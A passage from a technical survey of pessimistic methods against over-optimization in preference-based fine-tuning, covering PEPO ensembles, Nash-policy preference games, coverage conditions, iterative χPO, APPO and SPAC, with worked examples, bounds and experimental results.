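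*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with three responses whose average rewards are 1, 1.5 and 1. The data policy gives the second response 93% of the time, so its reward can be estimated well from the data. The reference policy gives the second response only 0.025% of the time and the third 99.95% of the time. With β = 0.001, the best policy under the mixed penalty gives the second response only about 12% of the time, even when computed with the exact rewards. The penalty discourages the response with the best-estimated reward because it is based on how rare a response is under the reference policy rather than the data policy.

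When Barla and colleagues ran the methods on this problem, both DPO and χPO failed. DPO failed for a different reason than χPO did. The data rarely contain the first and third responses, so their rewards can look too high by chance. When the reference policy matched the data policy, χPO worked and beat DPO.

The constrained min-max estimator avoids this difficulty because it needs only samples from the data policy. RPO's supervised term also needs only samples. Barla and colleagues group RPO with the methods that require knowledge of the data policy, but in their experiments they estimate this term from the recorded responses.

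### PEPO: a minimum over several models

Barla and colleagues propose PEPO (pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation), a three-step method that measures uncertainty by how much models disagree. Coste and colleagues had already used worst-case scores from several reward models in 2023, but PEPO uses DPO-style policies and needs no reward model.

1. Split the comparisons into L separate subsets of equal size.
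2. Train one policy π_ℓ on each subset with a modified DPO loss.
3. Score each response by the lowest implicit reward that any of the L policies gives it, and output the KL-regularised optimum for that score.

The third step has a simple solution. The lowest implicit reward is β times the smallest value of log(π_ℓ/π_ref), so multiplying π_ref by the exponential of the reward over β cancels π_ref. Leaving aside two corrections, the output is the smallest of the L probabilities, rescaled so that they add up to one:

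π_out(y | x) ∝ min over ℓ of π_ℓ(y | x).

Neither the data policy nor its probabilities appear anywhere. Two models are enough to show the effect:

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | PEPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| b | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.225 | 0.15 |
| c | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.225 | 0.08 |

Averaging gives b and c the same probability. PEPO gives c about half as much as b, because the models disagree about c more.

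PEPO takes the minimum separately for each response, as Ahmed and colleagues do, so the order of the maximum and the minimum does not matter. This method is more cautious than FREEHAND because the lowest score can come from a different model for each response.

The first correction removes the per-prompt constant in each model's implicit reward. Otherwise, the lowest score could reflect these constants instead of real disagreement. Barla and colleagues subtract from each log-ratio its average over the recorded responses to the same prompt in the other subsets. This serves the same purpose as the baseline in the min-max estimator, but it works only for prompts that appear in the data.

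The second correction comes from the modified loss, which fits a Bradley-Terry model with ties. The two responses' win probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability of a tie. For example, shifting the sigmoid by 0.5 means that two equally good responses each win 38% of the time and tie 24% of the time. Although the recorded comparisons contain no ties, the tie probability represents uncertainty and shrinks with more comparisons of the same pair. Barla and colleagues subtract a multiple of an upper bound on the tie probability from each response's score. For a response that never appears in the data, the deduction is of order 6e^(3R), or about 120 when R = 1, which is far more than any possible reward.

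### PEPO's guarantee

The theorem covers problems with S prompts and A possible responses, each with its own reward between 0 and R. With n comparisons and L equal to 3.5 · log(SA/δ), rounded up, PEPO's shortfall in the KL-regularised objective against any comparator is, with high probability, at most of order

√( C · e^R · S · A² · log(1/δ) / n ),

ignoring logarithmic factors and powers of R. C is the comparator's average density ratio relative to the true data policy. The guarantee is therefore of the single-policy type, and it holds for any β without knowledge of C or of the data policy.

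The required L is consistent with a simple calculation. Suppose each model has at least a 25% chance of underrating a given response. The chance that all L models overrate it is at most 0.75^L. Getting this chance below δ/(SA), which is small enough to cover all prompts and responses together, takes about 3.5 · log(SA/δ) models. Using more models than that hurts performance because each one trains on fewer comparisons. In a simulation with 20 responses, PEPO did best with L = 3, and larger ensembles learned more slowly.

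These numbers are impossible to meet for language models. If responses have 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, the theorem requires an ensemble of more than 7,000 models, and A² makes the bound too large to be informative for any dataset. The proof also assumes that repeated comparisons of the same pair are split evenly among the subsets. The version of UltraFeedback that Barla and colleagues use has one pair per prompt, so only one model ever trains on a given prompt. The other models' scores for that prompt depend on how they generalise, which the theorem does not cover.

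### Sampling from the ensemble

Computing π_out for a whole response would require summing min_ℓ π_ℓ(y | x) over all possible texts. Rejection sampling avoids this sum. It draws a response from one of the models, say model 1, accepts it with probability min_ℓ π_ℓ(y | x)/π₁(y | x), and draws again if the response is rejected. In the two-model example, it always accepts a and b, accepts c one time in eight, and needs about 1.5 attempts on average.

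The number of attempts is inversely proportional to the sum of the minimums, so it rises quickly when models disagree. In practice, acceptance rates fell sharply as training made the models diverge. Generating and judging answers to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts took about 80 hours on one A100 GPU, even with a limit of about 16 attempts per answer.

Barla and colleagues tried two rules that need less computation. One replaces the minimum with the average probability minus η times the standard deviation across models. With η = √(L − 1), the result is never above the minimum, and they state that the guarantee carries over. They found that η = 0.1 worked better, with about 1.2 attempts per answer and an evaluation time of about 4 hours, but it makes the rule much less pessimistic.

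The other rule takes the minimum one token at a time and renormalises at each step, so it never rejects anything. With this rule, the evaluation took about 1.25 hours on an A100. The rule is also more pessimistic. If one model lowers the log-probability of the first token by 1 and another does the same for the second token, each lowers the log-probability of the whole response by 1, but the token-level minimum lowers it by 2. The scores therefore stay pessimistic, but Barla and colleagues cannot bound the estimation error, so this rule has no guarantee.

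On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the η = 0.1 rule beat the starting model in 72.7%, 68.1% and 69.1% of comparisons after one, two and three epochs. The token-level rule did so in 67.8%, 65.4% and 65.3%, but it is faster, so Barla and colleagues used it for their larger experiments.

### Results on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters

The main experiments trained Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Yi-34B on UltraFeedback, with ensembles of two to four models. The models in an ensemble share one frozen network, and each adds a small adapter with roughly 0.5–1.5% as many parameters, so memory use grows little. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model compared the trained models' answers with those of the starting model.

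DPO's win rate rose in the first few epochs and then dropped sharply on all four base models. PEPO kept higher win rates throughout training, with larger gains on Yi-34B and Llama than on the two weaker models. Barla and colleagues report that PEPO's best epoch consistently beat the best epochs of χPO and DPO with fine-tuning. They expect the gap to narrow if the starting model generates the data, but they tested that case only on the three-response problem.

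PEPO may be stable partly because its models take fewer training steps, not only because of pessimism. Each model in an ensemble of four trains on a quarter of the data per epoch, so after four epochs it has taken as many steps as DPO has after one. Sampling from the average of the same models would show how much the minimum contributes. All runs also used a single random seed, and χPO, DPO and PEPO used β = 0.1, although this value imposes a stronger penalty in χPO than in DPO.

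The experiments also drop the part of the method that protects against overrating unseen responses. Barla and colleagues replace the tie deduction with a constant, which has no effect after renormalisation because it is subtracted from every response. The ensemble can then detect only errors on which its models disagree. If all the models overrate a response that no one compared, perhaps because they started from the same network, the minimum is also too high.

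PEPO also outputs a sampling rule over several models instead of a single trained network, so Barla and colleagues consider it suitable only as the last stage of training. They leave open whether a DPO-like method can achieve a single-policy guarantee for general policy classes when the data policy is unknown. χPO handles general classes but requires knowing the data policy. PEPO's theorem doesn't require this, but it applies only when every response is treated as a separate unknown.

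## Min-max estimators when preferences follow no reward

Every guarantee so far assumes that some reward function explains people's choices. A group can violate this assumption even if each of its members is consistent. Suppose a third of people rank three responses in the order a, b, c, a third in the order b, c, a, and a third in the order c, a, b. Two thirds of people then prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a, which is a cycle that no reward function can reproduce.

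Maximum likelihood still fits Bradley-Terry rewards to such data, but the result depends on how often the data policy gives each response. If the policy gives response a half the time and b and c a quarter of the time each, the best-fitting rewards are about 0.17 for c, 0 for a and −0.17 for b. Response c comes first only because it beats the most common response. A policy that maximises the fitted reward always gives c, although two thirds of people prefer b to c. Response c also has the highest win rate against the data policy, 54%, which is the measure IPO uses.

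### The preference game

The alternative is to model the comparisons themselves. A preference function p gives the chance that one response beats another, and its only constraint is that p(y, y′) + p(y′, y) = 1. For two policies, p(π, π′) is the average win rate of π when each policy supplies one response to the same prompt. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, propose the policy that solves

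maximise over π the minimum over π′ of p(π, π′).

This is a game between two policies, and its solution is a Nash policy. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) calls this solution a "minimax winner", a term from voting theory.

A Nash policy wins at least half the time, on average, against every opponent. If v is the win rate it guarantees, then by von Neumann's minimax theorem the opponent can hold every policy to a win rate of at most v, which guarantees the opponent 1 − v. The two sides of the game are interchangeable, so the two guarantees are equal and v = 1/2. In the cycle above, the Nash policy gives each response a third of the time.

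Munos and colleagues also argue that Nash policies are less sensitive to small changes in the population than policies that maximise a fitted reward. Suppose the first group grows to 34% of people, the other two shrink to 33% each, and the data contain every pair equally often. A policy that maximises the fitted reward then always gives a, although 66% of people prefer c to a. If the second group has the 34% instead, this policy always gives b. The Nash policy's probabilities differ by at most two percentage points between these populations.

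If a Bradley-Terry reward does exist, always giving the highest-reward response is a Nash policy. But win rates and average rewards can still rank other policies differently, as Munos and colleagues point out. Suppose one policy earns a reward of 10 on 30% of prompts and 0 on the rest, while another earns 1 on every prompt. The first has three times the average reward but wins only 49% of comparisons. A guarantee about win rates therefore differs from the earlier guarantees about expected reward.

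Because the game is symmetric, Swamy and colleagues need to train only one policy, which plays against itself. Each response's reward is its win rate against the policy's other responses. They prove that the average of the policies produced during training approaches a Nash policy if the update rule eventually does as well on average as the best fixed policy in hindsight. A person or model must judge new responses throughout training. If that judge is a preference model trained on a fixed dataset, its errors on rare responses can distort the policy's training, just as a reward model's errors can.

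### A second minimum over preference functions

The pessimistic version protects against those errors by adding another minimum. The plausible set now contains preference functions instead of rewards, and the learner looks for the policy that solves

maximise over π the minimum over π′ and over plausible p of p(π, π′).

Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025) report in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* that Cui and Du (2022) studied this approach for problems small enough to represent in a table, and that Ye and colleagues (2024) extended it to general classes of preference functions. Ye and colleagues target a Nash policy of a KL-regularised game, using an algorithm that Huang and colleagues describe as computationally inefficient because it builds the plausible set explicitly and searches it for the worst case.

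The second minimum makes the game asymmetric because it selects the preference function that is worst for π. So the learner usually can't guarantee a win rate of 1/2, and training one policy against itself no longer solves the problem.

The existing guarantees for this estimator rely on unilateral coverage, a condition from Cui and Du. The data must cover pairs in which one response comes from a Nash policy and the other from any policy at all. Huang and colleagues measure this by the largest value of

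π(y | x) · π_N(y′ | x) / (π_data(y | x) · π_data(y′ | x))

over all prompts, pairs of responses and policies π in the class, where π_N is the Nash policy. If the class contains every policy, this number is at least one divided by the probability of the rarest response. For language models it is far too large to be useful.

Unilateral coverage is demanding because a Nash policy has to do well against every response, including ones that neither it nor the data policy gives. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that covering only the Nash policy is not enough when several agents learn from comparisons. *REBEL* (2024) also assumes unilateral coverage for general preferences and conjectures that dropping the reward makes a stronger condition unavoidable.

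*Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) accepts that unilateral coverage is necessary in the worst case, but shows that on some problems the data need to cover only one well-chosen reply to the Nash policy instead of every possible reply. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) argues that the condition is circular, since checking it requires knowing the equilibrium the learner is trying to find.

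### How pessimism can favour an unseen response

Gupta and colleagues show what can happen without unilateral coverage. Suppose a always beats b in the data, and the data policy never gives a third response, c. The plausible set then allows any win rate for c against a and b. The table shows the lowest plausible win rate of three policies against each response. Mixing responses doesn't help an opponent, because the win rate against a mixture is an average of the win rates against its parts.

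| Policy | Against a | Against b | Against c | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always a | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always c | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Half a, half c | 25% | 50% | 25% | 25% |

The last policy is the pessimistic solution. Against an opponent that always gives c, a policy's worst-case win rate is half its probability of giving c, because c may beat every other response and only ties with itself. Against an opponent that always gives a, it is half the policy's probability of giving a. Giving a and c half the time each maximizes the smaller of these two win rates.

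So half the time, the learner gives a response that no one has ever judged. If a would beat c with probability γ, then always giving a beats the pessimistic policy with probability 1/4 + γ/2. (Gupta and colleagues report 1/2 + γ/2, but the pessimistic policy also gives a half the time, and those comparisons are ties.) At γ = 1, the covered policy of always giving a wins 75% of the time.

More unseen responses make the problem worse. With nine of them, the pessimistic policy gives a and each unseen response 10% of the time. If a would in fact beat all nine, a policy that always gives a wins 95% of comparisons against the pessimistic one. Language models have vastly more unseen responses than seen ones, so the pessimistic policy could give unseen responses almost all the time.

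With a reward and a fixed baseline, pessimism has the opposite effect. The score of a policy that never gives c does not depend on c's value, so avoiding c removes the uncertainty. In the preference game, the opponent can give c even if the learner doesn't, and the only response certain to at least tie with c is c itself.

This example does not need cyclic preferences, although Gupta and colleagues attribute the problem to them. If the plausible set contained only Bradley-Terry preferences and put no limit on c's reward, the worst-case win rates would be essentially the same. An opponent that always gives c would do best when c's reward is very high, and one that always gives a would do best when c's reward is very low. The unrestricted opponent makes c attractive. The regret form of the reward-based estimator also favoured the uncertain response when its comparators could have large density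 ratios.

### Restricting the opponent

Gupta and colleagues' remedy is to keep the same max-min problem but restrict the opponent's policy π′ to covered policies, meaning those whose responses the data represent well. They say this set includes every policy whose density ratio is at most √C. The limit is √C because a comparison involves two responses, so two policies that both satisfy it produce any given pair at most C times as often as the data policy does.

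In the example, the opponent can no longer give c, so the learner chooses to always give a, which has a worst-case win rate of 50%. The remedy also works if c is rare in the data rather than absent. Suppose c makes up 1% of the data, a and b share the rest equally, and there are too few comparisons to learn anything about c. If the density ratio is at most 2, the opponent can give c at most 2% of the time. The best policy then gives c about 1.5% of the time and a otherwise, and its worst-case win rate is about 49.7%.

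Like the regret form, this estimator requires knowing C and the data policy's probabilities. Gupta and colleagues' practical algorithm, P3O, replaces the hard limit with a KL penalty on the opponent.

Their Lemma 3.2 says that the learned policy π̂ nearly beats or ties every covered comparator. Let p⋆ be the true preference function, and let ε bound the average absolute difference between any two plausible preference functions on pairs from the data policy. If the plausible set contains p⋆, then every covered policy π satisfies

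p⋆(π̂, π) ≥ 1/2 − 2√(Cε).

The estimator's definition includes KL penalties, but the proof omits them. Without them, the argument is short when the covered set Q contains exactly the policies with density ratio at most √C.

1. Find a policy in Q that holds its own. Any mixture of two policies in Q is also in Q, so the minimax theorem applies to the game in which both sides must choose from Q. The game is symmetric, so Q contains a policy σ with p⋆(σ, π′) ≥ 1/2 for every π′ in Q.

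2. Bound the learned policy's true win rate from below. Since p⋆ is plausible and π is an allowed opponent, p⋆(π̂, π) is at least π̂'s worst-case win rate.

3. Compare π̂ with σ. The learner chose π̂ because no policy has a higher worst-case win rate, so π̂'s is at least σ's.

4. Bound σ's worst case. Let π′ and p be the opponent and preference function that give σ its lowest win rate. Then p(σ, π′) falls below p⋆(σ, π′), which is at least 1/2, by at most the average of |p − p⋆| over pairs with one response from σ and one from π′.

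5. Carry this error over to the data. Both policies are in Q, so the average of (p − p⋆)² over their pairs is at most C times its average over data pairs. Win rates differ by at most 1, so squaring a difference cannot increase it, and the average over data pairs is at most ε. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the error in step 4 is at most √(Cε).

The bound is therefore 1/2 − √(Cε), without the factor of 2. For this choice of Q, a more direct argument gives a better bound. The average of |p − p⋆| itself grows by a factor of at most C, so the error is also at most Cε, which is smaller than √(Cε) whenever the bound is informative. With C = 4 and ε = 0.01, the published lemma guarantees a win rate of 10%, the Cauchy-Schwarz version 30% and the direct version 46%.

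The likelihood argument from the reward-based proof turns this into a bound in terms of n. That argument showed that the mean squared error in win rates is at most 3 · log(2N/δ)/n for every plausible function, and it did not use the Bradley-Terry formula. With N counting preference functions instead of rewards, step 5 gives

p⋆(π̂, π) ≥ 1/2 − √( 3C · log(2N/δ) / n ).

The factor κ disappears because the learner no longer converts win rates into rewards. If log(2N/δ) = 20 and the policies have density ratios of at most 4, so that C = 16, the guaranteed win rate is 19% with 10,000 comparisons and 47% with a million.

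### Which policies count as covered

Gupta and colleagues formally define the covered set more broadly than a limit on density ratios would. For any two policies in the set and any two plausible preference functions, the mean squared difference between the functions on pairs from the two policies must be at most C times the mean squared difference on data pairs. The set can include policies with large density ratios if the plausible functions agree about their responses. For preferences linear in known features, the condition depends only on how much those features vary, much like the feature coefficient for rewards.

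However, the definition does not determine a unique set, because whether a policy belongs depends on which other policies are in the set. Suppose the data policy gives *a* 60% of the time and *b* and *c* 20% each, and the plausible functions disagree only about *b* against *c*. Data pairs match *b* with *c* 8% of the time, so if C = 4, pairs from any two policies in the set may match *b* with *c* at most 32% of the time.

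A policy that always gives b can belong to the same set as the data policy, since their pairs match b with c only 20% of the time. A policy that gives c 40% of the time and a otherwise can also share a set with the data policy, since its density ratio is 2, which is √C. But no set can contain both this policy and the one that always gives b, because their pairs match b with c 40% of the time.

The claim that the covered set includes every policy with density ratio at most √C is therefore false for some sets that satisfy the definition. The lemma still makes sense if the learner first fixes one suitable set and uses it for both opponents and comparators. The set of all policies within the ratio bound is the natural choice because whether a policy belongs to it depends only on that policy and the data policy.

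### Why covering the Nash policy is not enough

Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is insufficient under general preferences, which may seem to contradict the restricted guarantee. Their theorem concerns two problems that differ only in the true preference function. In each, some Nash policy has a density ratio of at most 2. Yet every learning algorithm has an expected duality gap of at least 1/8 on one of the problems, however many comparisons it receives and even if it is told that the true preference function is one of the two. A policy's duality gap is four times the amount by which its lowest win rate against any opponent falls below 1/2, so a gap of 1/8 corresponds to a win rate of about 47%.

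A three-response example shows why this happens. The data policy gives a and b half the time each and never gives c. The true win rates are those in one of these two columns:

| Comparison | Case 1 | Case 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a against b | 50% | 50% |
| a against c | 75% | 0% |
| b against c | 0% | 75% |

Always giving a is a Nash policy in case 1, and always giving b is one in case 2. Both policies have a density ratio of 2. But the data contain only comparisons of a with b, which look the same in both cases. A learner gets its best worst-case win rate across the two cases by giving each response a third of the time, and in either case some opponent still holds it to about 42%. The duality gap is therefore at least 1/3 for any number of comparisons.

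This could not happen if preferences followed a reward. A policy that earns almost as much as the best one would then be nearly as good as or better than every other policy, so matching a covered optimal policy would be enough. But when there is no reward, a policy that matches the Nash policy has no guarantee against other policies. In case 1, b ties with a but always loses to c, which a usually beats.

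The theorem does not contradict Gupta and colleagues' lemma, because the lemma requires the learned policy to do well only against covered policies, while Huang and colleagues require it to do well against every policy, including one that always gives c. In the example, any mixture of a and b meets the lemma's requirement perfectly, because it ties with every policy that gives only a and b. But if the learner always gives a and case 2 is true, it loses every comparison with c.

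Which measure is more useful depends on what the opponent represents. If the aim is to improve on policies that a developer could have justified from the data, covered policies are the right comparison. If people will compare the model's answers with those of an unrelated system, a guarantee against covered policies may be of little use in predicting the result.

### Iterative χPO

Huang and colleagues also give an algorithm, iterative χPO, for the harder measure. It extends their chi-squared method to general preferences and has three steps. It assumes that the reference policy produced the data.

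1. Fit a preference model to the comparisons by least squares. The model predicts the margin 2p − 1, which is 1 for a certain win and −1 for a certain loss.
2. Repeat for T rounds. In each round, score responses by their predicted margin against a response from the current policy. Then find a new policy that balances this score against the mixed chi-squared and KL penalty, while also staying close to the current policy. This update is a regression on m unlabelled pairs from the reference policy.
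3. Output an even mixture of the policies from all the rounds.

As in χPO for rewards, the chi-squared part of the penalty offsets the preference model's errors on responses far from the data, and the algorithm never searches for a worst-case preference function.

Let M be the number of policies in the class, N the number of preference functions and V a limit on the implicit reward gaps that the regression uses. With probability at least 1 − δ, the duality gap is at most, up to a constant factor and for every C ≥ 1,

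s(C) + C · ( V · log(M/δ)/√m + log(MN/δ)/√n ).

The term s(C) is how much the largest margin of any opponent over the learned policy shrinks when opponents are limited to policies whose chi-squared divergence from the reference policy is at most C for every prompt. It is small if some well-covered policy does almost as well against the learned policy as the strongest opponent does. Huang and colleagues call this condition local coverage. It is weaker than unilateral coverage because the data only have to cover a good reply to the learned policy, not every opponent. But a developer can't check it in advance because it depends on the learned policy.

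In the three-response example, s(C) can be as large as 1. If the algorithm always outputs response a and case 2 is true, response c has a margin of 1, while no covered opponent has a positive margin. The bound is then vacuous, as the impossibility theorem requires.

Huang and colleagues' proof first shows that no policy with a chi-squared divergence of at most C has a margin over the learned policy larger than about the second term. It adds s(C) only to extend the result from these covered opponents to all opponents. The bound for covered opponents is the same kind of guarantee as Gupta and colleagues' lemma, and it holds for every C at once, so the algorithm does not need C as an input. But it requires the policy class to contain the exact solution to every round's penalised problem, and for the bound to be informative, V must be small enough or there must be enough unlabelled pairs.

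## Training the policy and the adversary together

RPO, χPO and PEPO avoid searching for the worst reward while the policy trains. A more literal implementation of the min-max estimator trains the policy alongside a second network, an adversary that represents the worst reward or preference function compatible with the comparisons.

### Why the exact search is hard

For linear rewards, the plausible set is an ellipsoid and the worst reward in it has a formula. For neural networks, a learner can check whether a given network belongs to the set by computing its log-likelihood on all the comparisons, but it cannot list the members or know in advance which is worst for a given policy. Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) say in *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic* that it is unclear how to construct such a set for a language model. Kang and Oh point out in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline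 Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that if the effects of actions are also unknown, the exact estimator involves three nested optimisations, over policies, rewards and dynamics.

The worst-case reward depends on the policy, so every policy update changes the inner problem of finding that reward. Solving it from scratch each time would mean retraining a reward model thousands of times. Practical algorithms therefore alternate between small updates to the policy and the reward model, and these updates may never converge.

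The earlier example with two plausible models shows why. Action x is worth 1 in the first model and 0.49 in the second, while y is worth 0 and 0.51. Suppose each side always switches to its best reply. If the policy takes x, the adversary picks the second model. The policy then moves to y, which is worth 0.02 more there. The adversary switches to the first model, where y is worth nothing, and the policy goes back to x. If both sides instead take small gradient steps at the same time, they circle the solution without reaching it. A KL penalty on the policy damps the circling in this simple game, but that reasoning does not apply to two neural networks.

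### Averaging over the rounds

Over a full cycle, the policy takes x and y equally often, and an even split has the best worst case. Averaging the policies also works more generally. Let φ(π, r) be the policy's lead over the baseline under r, plus a penalty if r fits the data poorly, and let S(π) be the minimum of φ(π, r) over all rewards r. In each round t, the adversary finds the reward r_t that minimizes φ(π_t, r) for the current policy π_t, and the policy then shifts probability towards responses that r_t rates highly. After the last round, the learner outputs an even mixture of all the policies. Let ρ be the average regret, the amount per round by which the best fixed policy would have beaten this sequence of policies against the same rewards.

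1. One reward chosen against the whole mixture can do no more damage than a separate worst reward for each round. The mixture's score is therefore at least the average of φ(π_t, r_t).
2. By the definition of ρ, this average is at least the average of φ(π, r_t) minus ρ, for any comparator π.
3. No r_t can push φ(π, r_t) below S(π), so the mixture scores at least S(π) − ρ.

The regret ρ then adds to the suboptimality bound in the same way as τ, the error from imperfect policy search. The argument does not swap the maximum and the minimum, so it does not need a convex reward class. In Huang and colleagues' counterexample to RPO, the adversary would switch to the other reward as soon as the policy favoured one of the rare responses. But the argument requires solving the inner problem exactly in every round, and its guarantee applies to the mixture, not the last policy.

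### APPO, for control tasks

Kang and Oh apply this scheme to tasks with many steps and unknown dynamics, such as robot control. Their algorithm, APPO, uses M labelled pairs of trajectories and N unlabelled pairs, all from the data policy. The adversary minimises the policy's lead plus λ times the average absolute difference between its own reward gaps and those of the fitted reward r̂.

This penalty works because the data cover the comparator. If the comparator's density ratio is at most C over whole trajectories, a reward that misvalues the comparator by some amount must differ from r̂ on the data by at least 1/C of that amount. With λ above C, the penalty on such a reward exceeds the amount by which it misvalues the comparator. Let ε₁ be the average absolute error of r̂ in reward gaps on the data. The suboptimality is then at most (C + λ) · ε₁, plus optimisation and sampling errors. A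 large λ therefore loosens this bound, but the guarantee fails if λ is below C. The developer needs some idea of C beforehand to choose λ. Kang and Oh reject the raw log-likelihood as a penalty because, without a suitable weight, it gives no such guarantee.

Computing the lead directly would require running each new policy. APPO avoids this by training a value function f, which predicts the total reward from taking an action in a state and then following the current policy. Any such f implies a reward for each step: its value now minus its expected value at the next step. The policy's lead equals the sum, over the steps in the data, of how much f prefers the policy's action to the recorded one. Each round then has two updates:

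- Choose the f that minimises this sum plus the λ penalty on its implied rewards.
- Multiply each action's probability by the exponential of a constant times f, and renormalise.

After T rounds with H steps per trajectory, the suboptimality relative to the optimal policy is at most, up to a constant factor,

Cκ · √(H · log(N_r/δ)/M) + RH · √(max(HT · log(HN_f/δ), log(HN_p/δ))/N) + RH · √(log A/T).

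N_r, N_f and N_p are the numbers of candidate reward, value and dynamics functions, A is the number of actions and R bounds a trajectory's total reward. The first term comes from the labels, the second from the unlabelled trajectories and the third from stopping after T rounds. More rounds reduce the third term but increase the second, because the estimates have to hold for more policies. Halving the target error takes four times as many labels and sixteen times as many unlabelled trajectories, whereas FREEHAND needs four times as many of each. Kang and Oh say that their labelled-data rate matches FREEHAND's. However, if C is the largest density ratio, their error grows as C, while the constrained estimator's grows as √C, because Kang and Oh's proof transfers absolute errors instead of squared ones.

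The tested version differs from the theory in using the recorded next state instead of a model of the dynamics, two value networks to limit overestimation, and short trajectory segments. The experiments use Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, with preference labels computed from the true rewards. Some offline methods succeed even with meaningless rewards by staying close to the data, so the experiments use datasets on which training with random or constant rewards fails.

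The table gives success rates with 500 labels, averaged over five seeds. The middle column shows results for implicit Q-learning (IQL), a standard offline method, with the same reward model as APPO. The last column shows results for IQL with the true rewards.

| Task | APPO | IQL, learned reward | IQL, true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Button press | 53.5% | 10.1% | 88.3% |
| Button press with a wall | 64.3% | 0.3% | 56.3% |
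| Dial turn | 81.0% | 61.4% | 75.4% |
| Box close | 18.2% | 29.1% | 93.4% |
| Lever pull | 75.8% | 79.3% | 98.5% |
| Drawer open | 87.7% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Sweep into | 24.1% | 28.4% | 78.8% |
| Sweep | 26.8% | 87.0% | 98.3% |

Including the runs with 1,000 labels, APPO averages 55% and IQL with the learned reward averages 50%, but each method sometimes beats the other by a very wide margin. On the sweep task, APPO did even worse with 1,000 labels, at 17.4%, so a lack of labels does not explain its failure. Two of APPO's successes beat the policy trained on the true rewards, so part of the difference between the methods must come from how well each trains a policy rather than from robustness to reward errors.

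### SPAC, for language models

Ji and colleagues apply the same idea to whole responses. In their method, SPAC, the adversary chooses a reward function r_t to minimise the sum of the policy's lead in expected reward over the reference policy and λ times the negative log-likelihood of the comparisons. This is the penalised form of the min-max estimator. The policy update multiplies π_t(y | x) by exp(r_t(x, y)/η) and renormalises, so a larger η means smaller steps.

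Storing a separate reward network and computing this update exactly would be impractical for a language model, so they use DPO's substitution. The update implies that r_t equals η log(π_{t+1}/π_t) plus a constant for each prompt. Putting this into the adversary's problem gives a loss for the next policy directly. Write g(y) for log(π(y | x)/π_t(y | x)), let y be a fresh response from π_t and y′ a recorded one. The loss is the average of

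η · (g(y) − g(y′)) − λ · log σ(η · (g(w) − g(l))).

The first term lowers the probability of the model's own latest responses and raises that of recorded ones. The second term is DPO's loss with the current policy as the reference. RPO's supervised term only raises the probability of recorded responses, since it does not use the model's own samples. SPAC needs new samples in every round but no new labels.

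The theorem assumes that the policy class can represent the true reward through this substitution, and the substitution changes with π_t. The class must therefore contain the current policy reweighted by the true reward in every round. Let K be the square root of the largest ratio, over rewards in the class, of the mean squared error in reward gaps between the optimal policy and the reference policy to that on the data. If rewards lie between −R and R, the suboptimality is at most, up to a constant factor,

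(Kκ + R) · √(log(N/δ)/n) + R · √(KL(π⋆ ‖ π_1)/T),

where N is the number of policies in the class, π⋆ the optimal policy and π_1 the initial one. The data need to cover only the optimal policy, but the λ that gives this bound depends on K. Ji and colleagues contrast SPAC with earlier methods, including FREEHAND, that they say lower the reward of each response separately. FREEHAND in fact also takes its minimum over a policy's average reward, so SPAC's advantage over it is computational.

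The last term becomes small only after many rounds, but the experiments used three. With R = 1 and a KL divergence of 10, the regret bound in the proof is about 5.2 after three rounds, even though no two policies can differ by more than 2. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about 8,000 rounds.

They also changed the loss, because the λ required by the theory grows with √n and made training numerically unstable. They applied a log-sigmoid to the first term and used values of λ as small as 1. This turns the first term into a second DPO-style comparison, in which the recorded pair is the winner and the fresh response is the loser. They evaluated the model from each round separately, whereas the theorem covers the mixture of all rounds.

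The SPAC experiments fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, using a third of the prompts in each round. The comparison includes SPIN, which trains a model to prefer the dataset's answers over its own and corresponds to SPAC with λ = 0. The reported scores are the average over the six Open LLM Leaderboard tests and the score on the mathematics test alone.

| Model | Average | GSM8K |
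| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 60.10 | 39.65 |
| DPO | 61.95 | 36.01 |
| SPIN, best round | 62.68 | 38.97 |
| SPAC, first round | 63.05 | 38.67 |
| SPAC, third round | 64.47 | 40.86 |

SPIN's average fell after its first round, while SPAC's kept rising. Ji and colleagues suggest that pessimism limits overfitting and therefore forgetting. But these tests mostly have fixed correct answers, so they don't measure whether people would prefer the model's responses. All runs used one random seed, and DPO had a single round. Running DPO for three rounds with an updated reference would show whether SPAC's gain comes from its adversarial term or from the repeated updates.

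### Replacing the policy with best-of-n sampling

In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) attribute the instability to the policy having to optimise a different reward at each stage. They remove the policy network from the game and train the reward against a policy that draws n responses from a fixed model and keeps the one with the highest reward. No other way of choosing among those n responses does better under the current reward, so only the reward needs training. This puts the minimum over rewards on the outside, as does the swap that Liu and colleagues use for RPO.

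On Reddit summaries, best-of-n sampling with the pessimistic reward beat the human-written summary 39.2% of the time, compared with 32.0% for the ordinary reward. Xu and colleagues then trained a policy on the pessimistic reward using PPO with no KL penalty, and report results generally comparable to or better than those of DPO, RPO and χPO. A best-of-n policy has a density ratio of at most n relative to the model it samples from, so the reward is trained only against policies fairly close to that model. PPO has no such limit, so it can produce responses that this training never penalised.

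*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also applies pessimism to best-of-n sampling, but uses random network distillation instead of a trained adversary. One network learns to predict the outputs of a fixed random network, and large prediction errors mark unfamiliar inputs. The paper proves an improvement over ordinary best-of-n sampling only in a deliberately simplified model.

### P3O and its approximations

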